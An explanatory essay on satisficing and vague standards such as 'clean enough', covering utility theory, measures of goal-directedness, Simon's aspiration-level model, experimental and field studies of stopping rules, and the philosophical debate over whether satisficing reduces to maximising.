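# Satisficing and vague standards: pursuing goals such as "clean enough" without a function to maximise

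## What it means to maximise a function

Many everyday goals have a stopping point. Someone cleaning a kitchen wipes the worktop, looks at it, perhaps wipes again, and stops once it is clean enough. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, which means taking an option because it is good enough, without requiring it to be the best. The standard in the kitchen is also vague. It has no agreed sharp line, and it has borderline cases, such as worktops that are neither plainly clean enough nor plainly too dirty. Economics, decision theory and a large part of AI research usually describe an agent as having a function that gives every outcome a number, and as doing whatever makes that number as large as possible. Whether "clean enough" fits that description matters to anyone who has to give a machine an objective, and it bears on how two people who share a kitchen can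 settle on a standard. People who think it does not fit often mean quite different things, and the differences are hard to see without the standard theory of preference.

### From preferences to numbers

The theory starts from preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a comparison that belongs to someone. For example, Ana, who is cleaning the kitchen, prefers outcome X to outcome Y. If she likes them equally, she is indifferent between them. A ranking orders all the outcomes from most to least preferred, with ties allowed.

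A ranking carries more information than a single goal. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, a set of notes on utility theory, gives the example of someone who prefers coffee to orange juice and orange juice to tea. The goal "get coffee" doesn't help them decide what to do if the coffee has run out or would take thirty minutes to arrive. With the ranking, they can still choose juice over tea when there is no coffee.

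A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that a higher number means a more preferred outcome. Suppose Ana's evening can end in three ways:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Tidy kitchen, free evening | 10 |
| Spotless kitchen, evening gone | 6 |
| Greasy kitchen, free evening | 0 |

As long as Ana knows what each action will lead to, only the order of the numbers matters. Replacing them with 3, 2 and 1 would keep the same ranking, so a maximiser, meaning an agent that picks the option with the highest value, would behave identically.

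Under uncertainty the gaps between the numbers start to matter. Say Ana can scrub for two hours, which certainly leaves the kitchen spotless, or give it a quick wipe. The wipe has a 70% chance of leaving the kitchen tidy and a 30% chance of leaving grease that she only notices in the morning. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

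- Quick wipe: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- Full scrub: 1 × 6 = 6

A maximiser of expected utility wipes. If the 6 were a 9, the three evenings would keep the same ranking, but the maximiser would scrub, because scrubbing would have an expected utility of 9 and wiping 7.

The 6 comes from Ana's attitude to gambles. It is the right number if she would be indifferent between a spotless kitchen for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the tidy evening and a 40% chance of the greasy one. Frank Ramsey pioneered this method in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944. Utility in their sense summarises preferences and need not measure how much pleasure a clean kitchen gives anyone.

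### What a ranking needs

Not every set of preferences yields such numbers. For a finite list of outcomes without gambles, two conditions are enough. Completeness requires that, for any two outcomes, Ana prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she considers X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then she also considers X at least as good as Z, so her preferences do not run in circles. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls both assumptions "reasonable" and adds others to cover gambles.

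No function can represent preferences that run in a circle. If Ana would rather mop than dust, rather dust than scrub, and rather scrub than mop, then the number for mopping would have to be larger than itself. Many philosophers also think that circular preferences are irrational, and their best-known argument is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A. The dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, which leaves her with the stamp she started with and 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that stamps and money combine into packages she can compare, and that the next swap is always worth some further loss to her, however much she has already paid. A collector who can see where the trades lead may also refuse the second one.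 She then goes home with C, which she prefers to A, for the 10 cents she was willing to pay, and her preferences are still circular.

Completeness is more doubtful, at least as a demand of rationality. Ana may have no view on whether a clean hob with a sticky floor is better than a clean floor with a greasy hob, and having no view differs from liking the two equally. Often she does not need a view, since someone who prefers one of five options to all the others can choose without ranking the remaining four. *Decision Theory*, another entry in the same encyclopedia, reports that many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists make the weaker demand that Ana could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking transitivity or any other condition that rationality does impose.

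When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, preferences may need to meet a further condition before a utility function can represent them. The amount of grease on a worktop and the minutes Ana spends on it, for example, can both vary continuously. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, list continuity alongside completeness and transitivity. Roughly, if Ana prefers X to Y, she must also prefer anything close enough to X to anything close enough to Y. Their example of preferences that no utility function can capture is a lexicographic ordering, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. A lexicographic cleaner would give up any number of minutes for even a tiny reduction in grease, and would compare minutes only when the amounts of grease were equal.

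### Three claims

Someone who denies that "clean enough" is a function to maximise may be making any of three claims.

*The no-function claim* is that no utility function represents the goal. This is a claim about the structure of Ana's preferences, and it is true if they break one of the conditions above. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question completeness, arguing that a single number per outcome assumes people can put all their values on one scale, which they sometimes cannot. Korinek and Balwit argue instead that people track how far they are from where they want to be on several dimensions at once. These dimensions conflict in ways that change over time, and the resulting behaviour may be inconsistent with any utility function.

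"Represents" can have a weaker or a stronger sense here. In the weaker sense, a function represents Ana's preferences if it gives X the higher number whenever she prefers X to Y. Such a function may exist even if her preferences have gaps. But it also ranks the hob against the floor, where she has no ranking, so we can't recover her preferences from the numbers. The stronger sense requires that we can, and the no-function claim denies that any function represents her preferences in that sense.

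*The unwritable-function claim* is that a function exists but nobody can write it down. Korinek and Balwit describe human goals as "often amorphous or intuitively understood but difficult to express". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems on human feedback, shows that knowing a function exists can be of little use. Its subject is reward functions, which produce the numerical signals that developers train reinforcement-learning agents to accumulate. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as its user would wish. If H has any members, a suitable reward function exists, namely one that gives the agent a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. An agent that maximises this reward will stay within H.

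For a cleaning robot, that amounts to rewarding it when everything it has done so far counts as cleaning the kitchen acceptably. Nobody can program this without already having a test for which histories count. The agenda explicitly leaves open whether a trained model could represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, and whether the agent's behaviour would then come close enough to H. The proof also assumes that each history is definitely in H or definitely outside it, which is a lot to assume about a vague standard.

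*The unused-function claim* is that somebody could write the function down, but the person does not use it to decide. Ana could fill in the table of evenings above and never consult it, because she decides by looking at the worktop. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a long line of psychological research, going back to Simon, in which people satisfice instead of optimising. They add that many decisions people face are too hard to solve optimally with any feasible amount of computation. A utility function can still be useful when the agent does not use it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on designing agents with limited computing power, the designer uses the utility function to score the history that an agent produces, and the agent need not represent it. A robot that wipes until a sensor reading drops below a fixed value could score very well on its designer's function without computing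 it.

Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the others. Ana stops before the kitchen is spotless, but a function could still represent her goal, since the table of evenings also ranks a tidy kitchen above a spotless one. Her inability to state a formula supports at most the unwritable-function claim, since she also follows the grammar of her native language without being able to state it. Support for the no-function claim would have to come from a gap, a circle or a failure of continuity in her preferences. The no-function and unwritable-function claims also cannot both be true of the same goal, because the second implies that a function exists.

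### The function that fits any behaviour

The no-function claim faces an objection that looks fatal at first. Suppose Ana wiped for six minutes, answered the phone, wiped for two more and stopped. Define a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of events and 0 to every other. Ana maximised it. The trick also covers agents that respond to circumstances. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and set

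U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

Any behaviour maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does at each step and nothing higher to any alternative. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches, which also maximises expected utility for a suitable choice of function. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes that expected utility can "trivially describe any behavior" once the function ranges over histories of actions. Even the stamp collector who trades her way back to stamp A maximises such a function if "stamp A on arrival" and "stamp A after three trades" count as different outcomes, because she then never returns to an earlier outcome.

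Read literally, then, the no-function claim is false of everyone's behaviour. But an observer cannot use the function that refutes it to predict when Ana will stop, because the observer would need to know when she stops in order to write it down. Ana cannot use it to decide when to stop either, because a function of the same sort would fit whatever she did, including giving up after three minutes. The no-function claim is only worth arguing about if it concerns functions over outcomes, such as the state of the kitchen and how much of the evening is left, that could guide a choice before anyone makes it.

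*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines behaviour as directed at a utility function to the extent that assuming the agent is optimising that function predicts its behaviour better than chance. In the paper's simplest example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves one way or the other. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a two-way choice. One that moves towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. To rule out the trivial function that rewards whatever the agent does, the paper measures goal-directedness towards variables that exclude the agent's own actions, here whether the mouse gets the cheese. It mentions a penalty on complicated utility functions as an alternative.

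One of their small experiments applies directly to goals with a lenient standard. In a simulated grid, they enlarged the region that counted as reaching the goal and measured agents that behaved optimally for each size of region. The larger the region, the lower the agents scored for being directed at it, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded anyway. When the researchers instead scored the agents against whichever function best fitted their behaviour, the score stayed high. The agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so they looked as if they wanted those squares in particular. "Clean enough" is a large goal region. Ana could be careless and still end up with an acceptable kitchen, so her success is weak evidence that she was aiming for one. If she always starts with the worktop by the door, an observer may conclude that she cares about that worktop.

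The measure depends heavily on which variables the researcher picks, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, see a deeper problem. They suggest that it is hard to tell an agent that aims at a goal from one that aims at a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match by a certain margin rather than just winning. If Ana wipes down her kitchen one evening, she might want it clean, want it clean by nine o'clock, or want her mother not to comment on it. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only measures how well a chosen model fits the system.

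That conclusion may be too strong, since some models predict Ana's next evening better than others. But both the measurement and the claim that there is no function to maximise depend on the description chosen. Preferences that are circular when outcomes are described as "clean" and "dirty" may not be circular when they are described as "clean by nine" and "clean by ten". So anyone who makes this claim about "clean enough" has to say which outcomes the function would cover, and describe them coarsely enough that Ana could encounter the same one twice.

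## How satisficing works and how people do it

Ana wipes her worktop until it looks all right, which is roughly the procedure that Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s as an alternative to maximising. He objected that ranking every possible outcome and working out the probabilities demands too much of people, though he was not accusing them of being irrational. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He conceded that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind, but he looked for a procedure that an ordinary person could carry out.

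### Simon's model

The model consists of an aspiration level and a search. The aspiration level is the cut-off that the searcher uses. Any option that reaches it counts as satisfactory and any option below it as unsatisfactory, so the searcher needs only two values, 1 and 0. The options arrive one at a time. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a review of more than sixty years of research, summarise the basic procedure in three steps:

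1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Examine options until one meets or exceeds the level, and take it.
3. If no option does so within a fixed period, change the level by some amount and go back to step 2.

Simon's main example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One might object that this makes $16,000 and $25,000 both satisfactory, although any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never have the two offers side by side, because each buyer wants an answer before the next one arrives. He also replied that scoring outcomes as 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory) may fairly approximate a finer utility function if improvements beyond the cut-off add little. For Ana, a worktop well past clean enough might be slightly better than one that is only just clean enough, but not by enough to bother about.

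Because the searcher takes the first satisfactory option, two people with the same standard and the same options can choose differently if they look in a different order. Simon pointed out that a chess player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. Looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one also shortens the search. Simon tried this on two positions from the middle of a chess game, where the next sixteen moves could go in about 10²⁴ legal ways, and he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

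The aspiration level can change during the search. Simon suggested, as "a vague principle", that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Lowering the level eventually makes some option good enough, and raising it narrows the field when too many options qualify. The searcher can also keep the level the same and look for new options. If the grease on the hob won't shift, Ana can decide that the hob is fine as it is or buy a degreaser. Simon thought that more persistent searchers rely more on finding new options and less on lowering the level.

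Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in his 1956 paper *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, which imagines a simple creature that needs only food and can see a short way ahead. The creature wanders until it sees food, then heads for it. If food is not too scarce, it can survive without comparing food sources or having anything like a utility function. How well satisficing works therefore depends on the environment as well as the creature.

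### Several standards at once

Ana may care about her kitchen's worktop, hob and floor. For such cases, Simon gave each attribute its own aspiration level and counted an option as satisfactory only if it reached every one. Ana can't rank a kitchen with a sticky floor against one with a greasy hob, but this rule doesn't require her to. Both kitchens fail, so she keeps cleaning until the hob and the floor both pass.

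The rule is strict in that a gleaming hob cannot make up for a floor that falls slightly short. If Ana cannot get everything up to standard before bedtime, she has to lower at least one standard, and to decide which, she may have to make the comparison she had avoided by using the rule.

Simon compared satisficing to linear programming, a mathematical method for planning under limits such as a fixed workforce or a fixed supply of steel. A feasible plan stays within all the limits, and an optimal plan is the feasible plan with the highest pay-off. If the planner asks only that the pay-off exceed some amount, that requirement becomes one more limit, and any feasible plan is good enough.

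He later applied the same idea to organisations. *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) argues that an organisation's decisions usually aim for a course of action that satisfies a whole set of constraints, and that it makes more sense to call the whole set the goal than any one constraint. Suppose the manager of a café wants a kitchen that passes inspection, costs no more than £40 a night to clean and is ready by eleven. She could describe cleanliness as the goal and the money as a constraint, or the other way round. As long as she accepts any plan that meets all three requirements, both descriptions allow the same plans. They could lead to different choices only if she started to maximise one of the three. Simon had already used a similar case in *Administrative Behavior*, which Simonsen quotes in a summary. A park foreman chooses between jobs such as grass-cutting and clean-up work,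 and his values are "legislatively and socially determined standards of appearance, cleanliness, recreation use-value".

### A search worked through

A small example shows how the cut-off affects the result. Suppose Ana decides to hire someone to clean the kitchen. She gives candidates a trial one at a time and scores their work from 0 to 1, with all scores equally likely. Each trial subtracts 0.02 from her overall result. She hires the first candidate whose score reaches her cut-off, a.

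A candidate reaches the cut-off with probability 1 − a, so Ana needs 1/(1 − a) trials on average. The candidates who reach it have scores spread evenly between a and 1, with an average of (1 + a)/2. Her average net result is therefore

(1 + a)/2 − 0.02/(1 − a).

| Cut-off | Average number of trials | Average score of the person hired | Average cost of the trials | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
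| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

The best cut-off is exactly 0.8. Suppose Ana could hire someone who scored a and is deciding whether to try one more candidate. The next candidate has a probability of 1 − a of being better, and would then be better by (1 − a)/2 on average, so the expected gain from another trial is (1 − a)²/2. The trial is worth its cost as long as this gain exceeds 0.02, and the two are equal when (1 − a)² = 0.04, which gives a = 0.8. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, prove more generally that, for any distribution of values, the searcher should stop once the expected gain from examining another option no longer covers the cost of examining it.

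Ana can get the cut-off somewhat wrong without losing much, since any value between 0.7 and 0.85 gives her a net result of at least 0.78. She loses more by setting it too high than by setting it too low. A cut-off of 0.9 gives the same net result as one of 0.6, and at 0.95 she holds twenty trials on average and ends up with far less than she would at 0.5.

### What the searcher has to know

To use the cut-off, Ana only has to recognise a candidate who reaches 0.8. But she can't calculate it without knowing how the scores are distributed and what a trial costs in the same units as the quality of the cleaning. She also has to assume that the supply of candidates won't run out or get worse.

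Simon worked through the same problem for the house in an appendix to the 1955 paper. He derived the best acceptance price for each day, which equals the price the seller can expect on average if she doesn't sell that day and sets all her later acceptance prices optimally. (Likewise, Ana's best cut-off, 0.8, equals what she can expect from continuing to search.) He observed that the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of future offers to find that price. A seller without it will start with a high price, watch the offers that come in and adjust until she accepts one, without calculating any probabilities.

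A fixed cut-off can fail badly if Ana is wrong about the distribution. If her cut-off is 0.8 but no candidate in her town will ever score above 0.7, she will hold trials forever. A searcher can avoid this by lowering the cut-off after a run of failures.

A searcher can also set a cut-off from experience alone. In the "secretary problem", she sees candidates in random order, can rank them only against those already seen, and cannot go back to an earlier one. Artinger and colleagues explain that she has the best chance of ending up with the top candidate if she looks at about the first 37% without choosing any, then takes the first who beats all of them. The best of the early candidates serves as the aspiration level. She needs to know how many candidates there will be, but not how their quality is distributed.

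Artinger and colleagues' main conclusion is that how well satisficing works depends on how much the searcher knows. Under risk, when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, the searcher can calculate the best strategy, and satisficing typically does worse unless its cut-off happens to be the calculated one. They use "uncertainty" for situations in which nobody can list in advance everything that might happen, such as planning a picnic, an example they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. They argue that satisficing can match or beat much more elaborate methods in these situations.

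Some of their evidence comes from marketing, where practitioners predict that a customer will buy again if the last purchase was recent enough, and otherwise not. Wübben and von Wangenheim set out to show that a statistical model predicts better, but in purchase data from three industries the practitioners' rule did as well or better. The researchers could score the two methods because a prediction about a customer turns out right or wrong. It is much less obvious how to score Ana's decision to stop wiping.

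Simon argued for satisficing on the grounds that people generally don't know how much time, money or effort further search would take, and have no fixed weights for trading one attribute against another. It is still disputed whether someone who did know these things, and set the cut-off accordingly, would just be a maximiser who takes the burden of searching into account.

### Looking for cut-offs in the laboratory

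Researchers can learn little about whether people satisfice from final choices alone. Whichever cleaner Ana hires, an observer can suppose that this was the first acceptable candidate she tried, much as a utility function that gives 1 to whatever an agent does fits any behaviour. In the lecture *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, Dean (2017) derives two predictions that researchers can test if they know which options a person looked at and in what order. The first is that a person who hasn't examined every option will choose the last one they examined. The second is that the better the best option so far, the less likely the person is to keep searching.

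Caplin and colleagues found a way to observe the search as it happened. They offered students at New York University lists of 10, 20 or 40 money prizes, with each prize written as a string of additions and subtractions in words, so that working out its value took effort. In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They failed to choose the best prize in almost 38% of rounds, and on average their choices were worth $3.12 less per round than the best prize. With 40 prizes and the longer sums, they missed the best prize 65% of the time.

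The second experiment, with 76 students, tested the satisficing model. The students could change their selection at any point within two minutes and were paid according to what they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards, so they had a reason to keep the best prize found so far selected. Most of them searched one prize at a time and almost always switched to a more valuable one. For 68 of the 76, the pattern was clearly different from random switching. The researchers then estimated a cut-off for each type of list and checked whether students stopped above it and continued below it. The students did so in about 86% of decisions with the shorter sums and 78% with the longer ones, compared with 50% for someone who stops at random. A self-imposed time limit would not explain the results, because students who found a large prize early also stopped early.

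The estimated cut-offs varied with the task. With the shorter sums, the cut-off was $9.54 for lists of 10 prizes and $15.54 for lists of 40. With the longer sums, it was $6.36 and $10.84. People who take the effort of searching into account would be expected to set lower cut-offs for harder sums. The effect of list length is harder to reconcile with optimal search, since the best cut-off in the researchers' model does not depend on the number of options. Perhaps the students expected more from a longer list, which would be closer to Simon's idea of an aspiration level that depends on how easy good options are to find.

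The sharpness of a figure like $9.54 comes from the estimation method. Caplin and colleagues assumed that all students facing the same type of list shared one cut-off, with some random variation each time they decided whether to stop. In the fitted model, a student holding a prize worth $1 less than the cut-off still stops about 16% of the time, and one holding $1 more stops about 84% of the time. The researchers mention two readings of this variation. The students may have had an exact cut-off but misjudged what the prizes were worth, or they may have valued the prizes correctly but had only a rough idea of their cut-off. The method produces a single number in either case, so the experiment is no evidence that people have a sharp cut-off even for money, let alone for "clean enough", where there is no agreed quantity like dollars to measure.

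People also don't seem to use the cut-offs that a calculation would recommend. In the second experiment, the best cut-off fell as the two minutes ran down, because later selections were less and less likely to count, but the researchers found no sign that the students' cut-offs fell too. In *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market* (Brown, Flinn and Schotter, 2011), people searched for a wage under constant conditions, so the best cut-off stayed the same, but the lowest wage they would accept dropped sharply as the search went on, as Simon expected of a disappointed searcher.

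Practice may narrow the gap. Artinger and colleagues cite several studies in which people who could learn from experience came close to the optimal stopping rule. Ana has cleaned her kitchen many times, but she rarely finds out whether she stopped at the right moment.

Other experiments found mixtures of satisficing and other strategies. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements while they chose between options under time pressure. People were good at picking the best of the items they had looked at, and their rule for stopping combined features of optimal search and satisficing. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012), in *A Satisficing Choice Model*, also tracked people's eye movements as they chose between familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate aspiration level for each attribute predicted the choices much better than a model based on expected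 utility. After people found a packet that met all their levels, they kept looking for a while to check it. Ana might be making the same kind of check when she bends down to see the worktop against the light.

### Taxi drivers and car dealers

The closest case to Ana's in this research is probably that of a taxi driver deciding when to go home. An older hypothesis held that drivers stop once they have earned a target income for the day. If they could tell that demand was high, this would make them stop too early on good days. In a 2020 study, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs found that drivers' hourly earnings are barely predictable. They compared how well two utility models and four satisficing rules predicted when drivers ended their shifts. For the vast majority of drivers, the best predictor was a rule of stopping after a fixed number of hours or a fixed amount of income.

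The largest study of satisficing in the field concerns used cars. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) used online data and interviews to study 628 dealers and found that 97% set prices with an aspiration-level rule. The dealer starts with a high price, keeps it fixed for a while, then lowers it, and so on until the car sells. Dealers adjust the starting price, the waiting time and the size of the cut to local conditions such as the number of competitors.

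A standard economic model of competing sellers describes the market as a whole quite well, but not how individual prices behave. In particular, it does not predict what Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox", in which a dealer asks different prices for two nearly identical cars because one has been on sale longer. In an earlier version of the study, *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, they also reported first evidence that the dealers' rule can earn more than the economic model's strategy.

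This is strong evidence of the dealers' procedure, because anyone can see the price changes and the dealers described their methods in interviews, but it is weaker evidence of their goals. A dealer presumably wants more money rather than less and uses an aspiration level because nobody knows what the next buyer will pay. Making money is a comparative goal, meaning a goal of having more of something, with no point at which it is met. Ana may instead use an aspiration level because she only wants her kitchen to be clean enough. An observer who saw only when each of them stopped could not tell these reasons apart.

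The taxi and car studies share authors with the 2022 review, and Gigerenzer has argued for decades that simple rules often work well. Neither fact is a reason to dismiss the results, but independent replications would make them more convincing.

### Maximisers and satisficers as types of people

A separate line of research treats satisficing as a personality trait. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, asked people how far they agreed with thirteen statements, for example that they never settle for second best. The researchers called people with high scores maximisers and people with low scores satisficers. Maximisers reported less happiness and life satisfaction, and more depression and regret, than satisficers. These are correlations, so it could also be that unhappy people find it harder to settle on an option.

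The more serious problem is that the scale may not measure a single trait. Nenkov, Morrin and colleagues, including Schwartz himself, found in 2008 that its statements fall into three groups, about having high standards, searching through many alternatives and finding decisions difficult. Someone could easily have one of these traits without the others. In the same year, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse used a different questionnaire for the tendency to maximise in *Are Maximizers Really Unhappy?* and found no correlation with life satisfaction. They concluded that the apparent link between maximising and unhappiness may be due to poor measurement.

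A person can also have high standards without maximising in Simon's sense. Ana's mother might clean the kitchen until no surface feels sticky and no tap has a water mark, and then stop. She would agree with the statements about high standards, but she is a satisficer with a high aspiration level, because she accepts the first result that meets it.

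## Whether satisficing is maximising with the costs counted

Many philosophers and economists would say that Ana's mother is a maximiser, even though she stops at the first result that meets her high standard. She could polish the taps for another hour, but she would miss her film and spend the hour worrying about water marks. Once we count the film and the worry, stopping may be the best thing she can do. On this view, satisficers are maximisers, but observers overlook some of the drawbacks of continuing.

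Michael Slote, whose *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) is the classic philosophical defence of satisficing, noted in his Tanner Lectures in the 1980s that philosophers and economists usually assume that practical rationality requires maximising. Everyday examples rarely undermine this assumption. In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum (2015) imagines buying a decent pair of shoes in the second shop he visits. A friend points out that Toronto has dozens more shoe shops, one of which very probably sells a nicer pair for less. He keeps the shoes anyway, which seems reasonable. A maximiser can agree with that choice, because more shopping would mean missing coffee with the friend and dealing with more sales clerks.

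### Tenenbaum's dilemma

Anyone who thinks that satisficing is a real alternative to maximising has to say when a person may knowingly take less than the best. Tenenbaum considers two possible rules:

- **General permission.** There is some level of value such that a person may choose any option that reaches it, simply because the option is good enough, even if a better one is available.
- **Restricted permission.** A person may do this only in certain situations, and something about the situation explains why.

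Suppose someone is selling her house and regards $150,000 as good enough. It seems fine for her to accept an offer of $150,000, even if she could probably get more by holding out. But if a buyer makes two otherwise identical offers, one of $150,000 and one of $160,000, taking the lower one would be irrational. The general permission to accept whatever is good enough allows it anyway, because $150,000 is still good enough. It would also allow her to choose the worse of two ice creams with the same price and calories.

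The restricted permission gives the right answer in both cases, since holding out for a better offer means weeks of anxiety and unsettled plans, while choosing between two offers on the same sheet of paper does not. But a maximiser can take the anxiety into account too. The seller accepts a lower price because she also wants peace of mind and has other uses for her time. In Tenenbaum's phrase, she is a local satisficer but a global maximiser. So the general permission allows too much, and the restricted one seems no different from maximising.

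One might object that this ignores the seller's freedom. She may accept $150,000, but she would be no less rational if she held out for $155,000 or $160,000. If she were maximising, we would expect a single best stopping point, or an implausible tie between many. Tenenbaum offers the maximiser two replies. The best rule of thumb available to her may be too coarse to distinguish between these stopping points, in which case any of them is fine. Or her preferences may have gaps, so that they don't determine how much money another week of uncertainty is worth to her. But standard utility theory requires complete preferences, so a maximiser who appeals to gaps partly concedes that no function represents the goal.

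Tenenbaum calls a satisficing rule "proper" if it is correct for some reason other than maximising expected utility. The dilemma makes it doubtful that any such rule exists.

### Taking less when more is free

Slote thought that satisficing could be rational even without hidden costs. He described a man selling his house who wants a good price rather than the highest possible one. The man accepts the first suitable offer, although waiting a few days would involve no cost or risk. He isn't anxious about the sale or squeamish about money, just moderate in what he wants. Slote also thought it could be rational to choose the worse of two satisfactory options, because rational people don't always need a reason for choosing one thing over another. For example, a woman can grab a blouse from her wardrobe without being able to explain why she took that one.

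Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, rejects this defence. Turning down a good offer is risky in real housing markets, which is why we think that the man may accept it. Slote can't stipulate that there is no risk and still rely on that intuition. If the man receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time, he can't justify taking the lower one by saying that it is satisfactory, since the higher one is satisfactory too. The woman may have a good reason not to spend time choosing a blouse, but that would justify grabbing whichever comes to hand, not deliberately taking one that she recognises as worse.

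Philip Pettit, who replied to Slote in 1984, defended a narrower view. He proposed taking, roughly, the first option above a threshold, which makes sense when a person doesn't know what else will turn up. But he agreed with Schmidtz that whatever makes one option better than another is also a reason to choose it. In later work with Geoffrey Brennan, he argued that people may do best overall if they learn to aim at the good enough for its own sake. Someone with this habit wants only a clean enough kitchen and isn't calculating anything, but the habit is justified because it produces the most good.

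Tucker (2017), in *How to Think About Satisficing*, argues that most defences of satisficing, including Slote's, rely on some consideration that competes with getting the best. Slote's moderate person has a standing reason to choose the best option, but the fact that she doesn't need it counts against choosing it. Tucker is interested in a purer case, in which a person knows all her options and how they rank, nothing competes with getting the best, and she chooses less because good enough is all she ultimately wants. Suppose Ana has two cloths by her sink. Both would get the worktop clean enough in the same time, but one would get it slightly cleaner. May she use the less effective one?

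Critics say she may not. If one option is better, she has some reason to choose it, and she can disregard that reason only if something else weighs against it. Tucker accepts that she has a reason to choose the better cloth but denies that she needs a competing reason to disregard it. He suggests that some reasons make a choice acceptable without making the alternatives wrong. On this view, Ana needs an excuse to refuse an improvement that would bring a dirty worktop up to standard, but can take or leave any improvement beyond that. Michael Byron and others have charged that she frustrates her own aim, but she only wanted the worktop clean enough, and either cloth will get it that clean.

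Tucker calls the result a stalemate, because the critics have not argued for the premise he rejects and he has not shown that reasons work as he suggests. Intuitions about house prices may not settle the matter, because money has so many uses that the seller can always do something with another $10,000. Ana, however, may have no use for extra shine on a worktop. In that case, she doesn't think the cleaner worktop is better, she gives up nothing by using the other cloth, and a maximiser with her preferences would be equally happy with either. The general permission is controversial only if she thinks the cleaner worktop is better and still doesn't choose it.

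Philosophers have been even less receptive to satisficing in ethics. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, reports that they have widely rejected it for more than twenty years because it lets people do less good than they could for no reason. Van Roojen (2004), in *The plausibility of satisficing and the role of good in ordinary thought*, argues that satisficing can be rational without serving to maximise anything, if some of our reasons for acting aren't about maximising value. A promise might give us such a reason. If Ana has promised her flatmate a kitchen fit to cook in, the promise gives her a reason to clean to that standard and none to go further. Tucker doubts that such cases should count as satisficing, because the strength of the promise, rather than the kitchen's being good enough, seems to justify what she does.

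### Satisficing within a larger plan

Schmidtz rejects Slote's argument but thinks that satisficing is often rational. He distinguishes between a local optimum, which is the best result in one part of a person's life, and a global optimum, which is the best result for her life as a whole. Someone who sought the best possible kitchen, wardrobe and career all at once would make her life as a whole worse, so people set limits on each pursuit. Ana can limit her effort by giving herself an hour to get the kitchen as clean as she can. She can also limit the result she insists on, by stopping when the kitchen is clean enough. It often makes sense to do both, because with only a time limit she would use the full hour even if the kitchen was clean enough after twenty minutes.

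Schmidtz thinks satisficing makes more sense when people know exactly what they are looking for and care little about the gap between satisfactory and best. His colleague Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one that had at least 85% of them. The first house he saw had 85%, and he bought it. Someone with only a vague idea of what she wants would usually do better to set a time limit, look around and take what she likes best.

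Schmidtz argues that a satisficer is not a maximiser, even with the costs counted, because the two stop for different reasons. A satisficer stops when the best option she has found so far is good enough. A sophisticated maximiser stops when the expected gain from looking further no longer covers the cost, which is the rule behind Ana's best cut-off for hiring a cleaner. They might stop at the same moment, but the satisficer doesn't need to know the gain or the cost. Describing her as a maximiser credits her with calculations that she did not make and often lacked the information to make. Schmidtz claims that satisficing is justified by how well it makes her life go as a whole. *We Are Optimizers* criticises the arguments for satisficing as an independent ideal but reaches a similar position, using satisficing as a tool to build an account of optimising that does not demand too much of people.

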